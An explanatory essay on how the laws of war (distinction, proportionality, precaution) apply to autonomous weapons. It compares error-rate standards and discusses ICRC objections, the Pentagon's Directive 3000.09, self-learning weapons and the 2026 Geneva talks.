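Attackers have three main duties: distinction, proportionality and precaution. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out in detail. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core of all three duties as customary law.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The rule protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and it also protects wounded and surrendering soldiers.

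Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An attack that kills civilians can therefore be lawful, so counting civilian deaths does not measure how many violations occurred.

Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. They must also call off an attack if they learn that the law protects the target. "Feasible" means practically possible given the military and other circumstances.

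These duties bind the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. The ICRC stresses that a person always decides to launch an autonomous weapon, even if its software then picks the target. A false positive is not automatically a violation, because the user may have taken every feasible precaution. An attack can also be unlawful even if the weapon hits a real tank. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it has attacked indiscriminately.

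Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins when the weapon is activated, the last point at which a person has to make a judgement. On this view, users must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its search area and at any time until it stops. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army uses for a while to carry soldiers. The bus is a lawful target only during that use. A weapon launched while the soldiers are aboard might reach the bus an hour later, when it is carrying families. A tank's status is much more stable. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships.

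No single error rate could express these duties. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, and a weapon that is safe enough over open sea may be far too dangerous near a market. Judges ask what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have foreseen, as the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. Error rates still matter as evidence of what was foreseeable. For example, a commander who knows that a weapon mistakes one bus in ten for a troop carrier can foresee that it may hit a bus.

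### Four standards applied to one weapon

Suppose an army wants to destroy enemy vehicles near villages and can choose among several methods that are about equally good at finding them. In this invented example, its average soldiers attack something they shouldn't 50 times in every 1,000 attacks, and a new autonomous weapon does so 30 times. The army's best remote pilots make 20 such errors when a colleague checks each target. The same pilots make ten when the weapon's software advises them. The defence ministry has set a limit of 40 such errors per 1,000 attacks.

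| Standard | Wrongful attacks allowed per 1,000 | Result for a weapon that makes 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average soldier | Fewer than 50 | Pass |
| Better than the best available human-operated alternative | Fewer than 20 | Fail |
| Better than a human and machine together | Fewer than 10 | Fail |
| Good enough in absolute terms | No more than 40 | Pass |

Ronald Arkin and Kevin Jon Heller mostly use the average soldier as their benchmark. This is reasonable if the weapon will replace average soldiers. But the average includes exhausted and badly trained troops, just as the benchmark for self-driving cars includes drunk drivers, and an army can often improve on that average without autonomous weapons.

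The standard closest to the duty of precaution compares the weapon with the best available alternative. If the remote pilots are free and can reach the target, the army should normally use them, because they would cause less civilian harm for the same military result. If they are busy elsewhere, using them may not be feasible. But an army can make this standard easier to meet by neglecting its people. For example, the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-harm staff before the Minab strike would have made a machine look better.

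In this example, a human and machine working as a team are the hardest standard for the autonomous weapon to meet, but this isn't always so. A pilot who overrules good advice or accepts bad advice can make the team worse than the software alone. The team may also be unavailable. Suppose jamming cuts the pilots' link in 400 of the 1,000 attacks. If the army uses the autonomous weapon for those 400 and the team for the rest, it makes 18 wrongful attacks, compared with 30 if it uses the autonomous weapon for all 1,000. If it calls off the 400 attacks, it makes six. So a weapon that is worse than the team might still be useful when the link fails, but only if carrying out those 400 attacks justifies the 12 wrongful ones among them.

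Of the four standards, only an absolute one can lead to the conclusion that nobody should attack. If the ministry lowered its ceiling to five, no method in the example would meet it. Aviation regulators apply an absolute standard to airliners by requiring that failures likely to destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable", which they usually interpret as no more than one in a billion flight hours. But an absolute standard used alone can allow a weapon when a safer alternative is available, as the ministry's ceiling of 40 does.

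The most defensible approach combines an absolute limit with a comparison against the best feasible alternative. The law already has a similar structure. An indiscriminate or disproportionate attack is illegal even if every other army would have done worse, and an attack that passes those tests is still illegal if the attacker ignored a feasible way to spare civilians.

A ministry needs evidence that the weapon meets whichever standard it chooses. If testers ran 100 trials and saw three wrongful attacks, the true rate could still be about 8%, so they couldn't show that the weapon was better than an average soldier who errs 5% of the time. At the same observed error rate, they would need roughly 400 trials to show this with 95% confidence, and more if the soldiers' own rate was uncertain.

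### The case for counting wrongful deaths

If the autonomous weapon in the example replaced average soldiers, it would make 20 fewer wrongful attacks in every 1,000. Banning it would then lead to more deaths, and a family gains nothing from knowing that a person rather than a program killed their child. Heller's evidence on tired and frightened soldiers makes this a serious argument against a ban.

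The US government made a related argument before the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It told other governments that appropriate use of autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

But the benefit disappears if the army attacks two-thirds more often because the weapon is cheaper and safer. Greater accuracy also doesn't protect civilians when the weapon's users send it to a gas station, as in Zaporizhzhia.

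The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) responds to the promise of precision by arguing that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", not better outcomes for civilians. This is weak evidence about error rates, because the devastation may come from the number of attacks or from commanders who accept many civilian deaths. It is better evidence against assuming that armies will use greater precision to spare civilians.

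### Unpredictability

The main practical objection from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is that users can't foresee what an autonomous weapon will do. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the ICRC contrasts these weapons with a bullet, which has a distinct and predictable path. The ICRC also takes the legal position that using a weapon whose output the user can't understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing", and it wants a treaty to prohibit such weapons.

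If autonomous weapons performed better than human operators in tests that resembled actual use, that would answer much of the objection that their decisions can't be explained. Commanders can't explain what happens in a soldier's brain either, and rely on training and past conduct to predict what the soldier will do. Explanations are useful mainly because they help users foresee failures in untested conditions, which a low average error rate can't do.

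The ICRC is particularly doubtful about complex swarms, whose behaviour users could predict only as a set of probabilities. Artillery crews also work with probabilities, because shells scatter around the aim point. But gunners know roughly where their misses will land, whereas a swarm could make errors anywhere it can search. A smaller search area would therefore help even if the software didn't improve.

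Attacks on people raise a harder problem, because a person can gain the law's protection within seconds. The ICRC notes that a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. Sending a swarm that can't recognise surrender could violate the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

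The ICRC argues that signs of surrender vary too much for a general target profile to cover. Better software might learn to recognise the common signs, and soldiers under fire miss them too. Researchers could partly test whether the ICRC's claim will remain true by showing the same staged surrenders to software and to soldiers.

### Responsibility and delegation

Human Rights Watch has long argued that nobody could be held responsible for some unlawful killings by autonomous weapons. Courts can't punish a machine. A commander who didn't intend or foresee the killing may not be criminally liable, and victims would struggle to sue a developer who worked on the software years earlier in another country. The UN human rights office also raised concerns about accountability before the November conference, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

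Greater accuracy would make mistaken strikes by autonomous weapons rarer but wouldn't settle who is responsible for those that still occurred. People often escape punishment for mistaken strikes too. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, for example. Autonomy could widen this gap in accountability because the person who activates the weapon doesn't choose the specific target. Governments could narrow it by keeping records of what each weapon detected, compensating victims without requiring proof of fault, and punishing commanders who activate weapons recklessly.

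Human Rights Watch and the ICRC object to handing life-and-death decisions to machines. On the moral view behind this, a person should not die because sensor readings matched a profile, when nothing involved in choosing him could understand what his death means. The objection covers even enemy soldiers whom the law allows an army to kill, so reducing a weapon's errors, even to zero, would not resolve it.

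Some people object to autonomous weapons because machines don't understand death. Critics of this objection can reply that mines and artillery shells don't either, and that bombardiers often know nothing about the people below them. Its defenders can answer that a person chose where the shell would land. That answer doesn't help with mines, but most states have banned anti-personnel mines.

Supporters of this view should also admit that if machines became more accurate than every human alternative, refusing to delegate would mean accepting more wrongful deaths to preserve human decisions. Some people will accept this, as many accept limits on police powers that let some criminals escape. Their position is coherent, but they cannot defend it by claiming that it always saves lives.

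The ICRC's proposals don't rest on this moral view alone. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, but would let autonomous weapons attack tanks and warships, even though these have crews. The distinction makes more sense as a way to reduce legal errors, because software can identify a tank more reliably than it can tell whether a person has surrendered.

### What the Pentagon requires

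The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets no numerical error rate. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to launch the weapon, so a person does not have to approve every attack.

The Directive requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests before a weapon is fielded. These must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The Directive does not require a comparison with human operators, so officials could approve a weapon that does worse than a remote crew or reject one that does better than the average soldier.

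The Directive is also meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Measures that serve this aim include limits on time and area, protection against tampering, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, though not the legal review. The waiver is a significant weakness, since urgent need is most likely in wartime, when an army may send a weapon into conditions that its testers never considered.

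These are the requirements of the 2023 text, which the review that the White House ordered in 2026 could tighten or loosen.

### Weapons that keep learning

Under the 2023 text, a weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. Developers can meet this requirement if they train the software beforehand and keep it fixed in the field, because they can then test each new version before distributing it.

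A weapon that learns from its own missions is much harder to certify. Suppose 100 drones start with the same software and each adjusts it after every flight, so that they soon run 100 different programs. Ruling out a failure rate of 2% takes about 150 trials without a failure, so the fleet would need 15,000, and the results would be out of date after the next flight. An enemy could also influence what the drones learn, for instance by repeatedly showing them decoys.

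The ICRC considers weapons especially dangerous if their functioning can change after an attack has started, because they may use force in ways that their users didn't foresee. Armies can avoid most of this problem by collecting data in the field but retraining and testing the software elsewhere. However, the weapons then adapt more slowly. If the enemy changes its camouflage, for example, drones may keep missing targets until engineers have tested a new version.

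### What governments agreed in Geneva

The review conference of 16–20 November 2026 endorsed a set of "elements" that government experts had agreed on in September. According to 日本時事新聞, these include responsible human command and control, limits on target types and on an operation's scale, duration and area, and, where feasible, a way to stop or disable the weapon. They also include safeguards against biased data and automation bias, and the principle that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

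The experts' July draft contained more on performance. As quoted in the ICRC's working paper, the draft required the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". It also called for testing in realistic and variable conditions. But "adequately" doesn't specify whether to compare the weapon with an average soldier, the best alternative, a human-machine team or a fixed limit, so a state could use whichever standard its weapon passed.

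The experts did not agree on the strictest proposals. The ICRC wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to limit others to targets that are military by nature. Earlier drafts included that limit, but the July draft dropped it. The July draft did prohibit using weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, although this largely restates existing law.

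The experts are to draft an instrument by 2028 that is meant to explain how the law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. They work by consensus, so one government can block a stricter requirement for predictability or human control. The United States prefers a non-binding text, partly because governments could revise it more easily as technology changes. Ease of revision is a good reason to keep detailed test methods out of a treaty, but it doesn't justify making testing itself optional.
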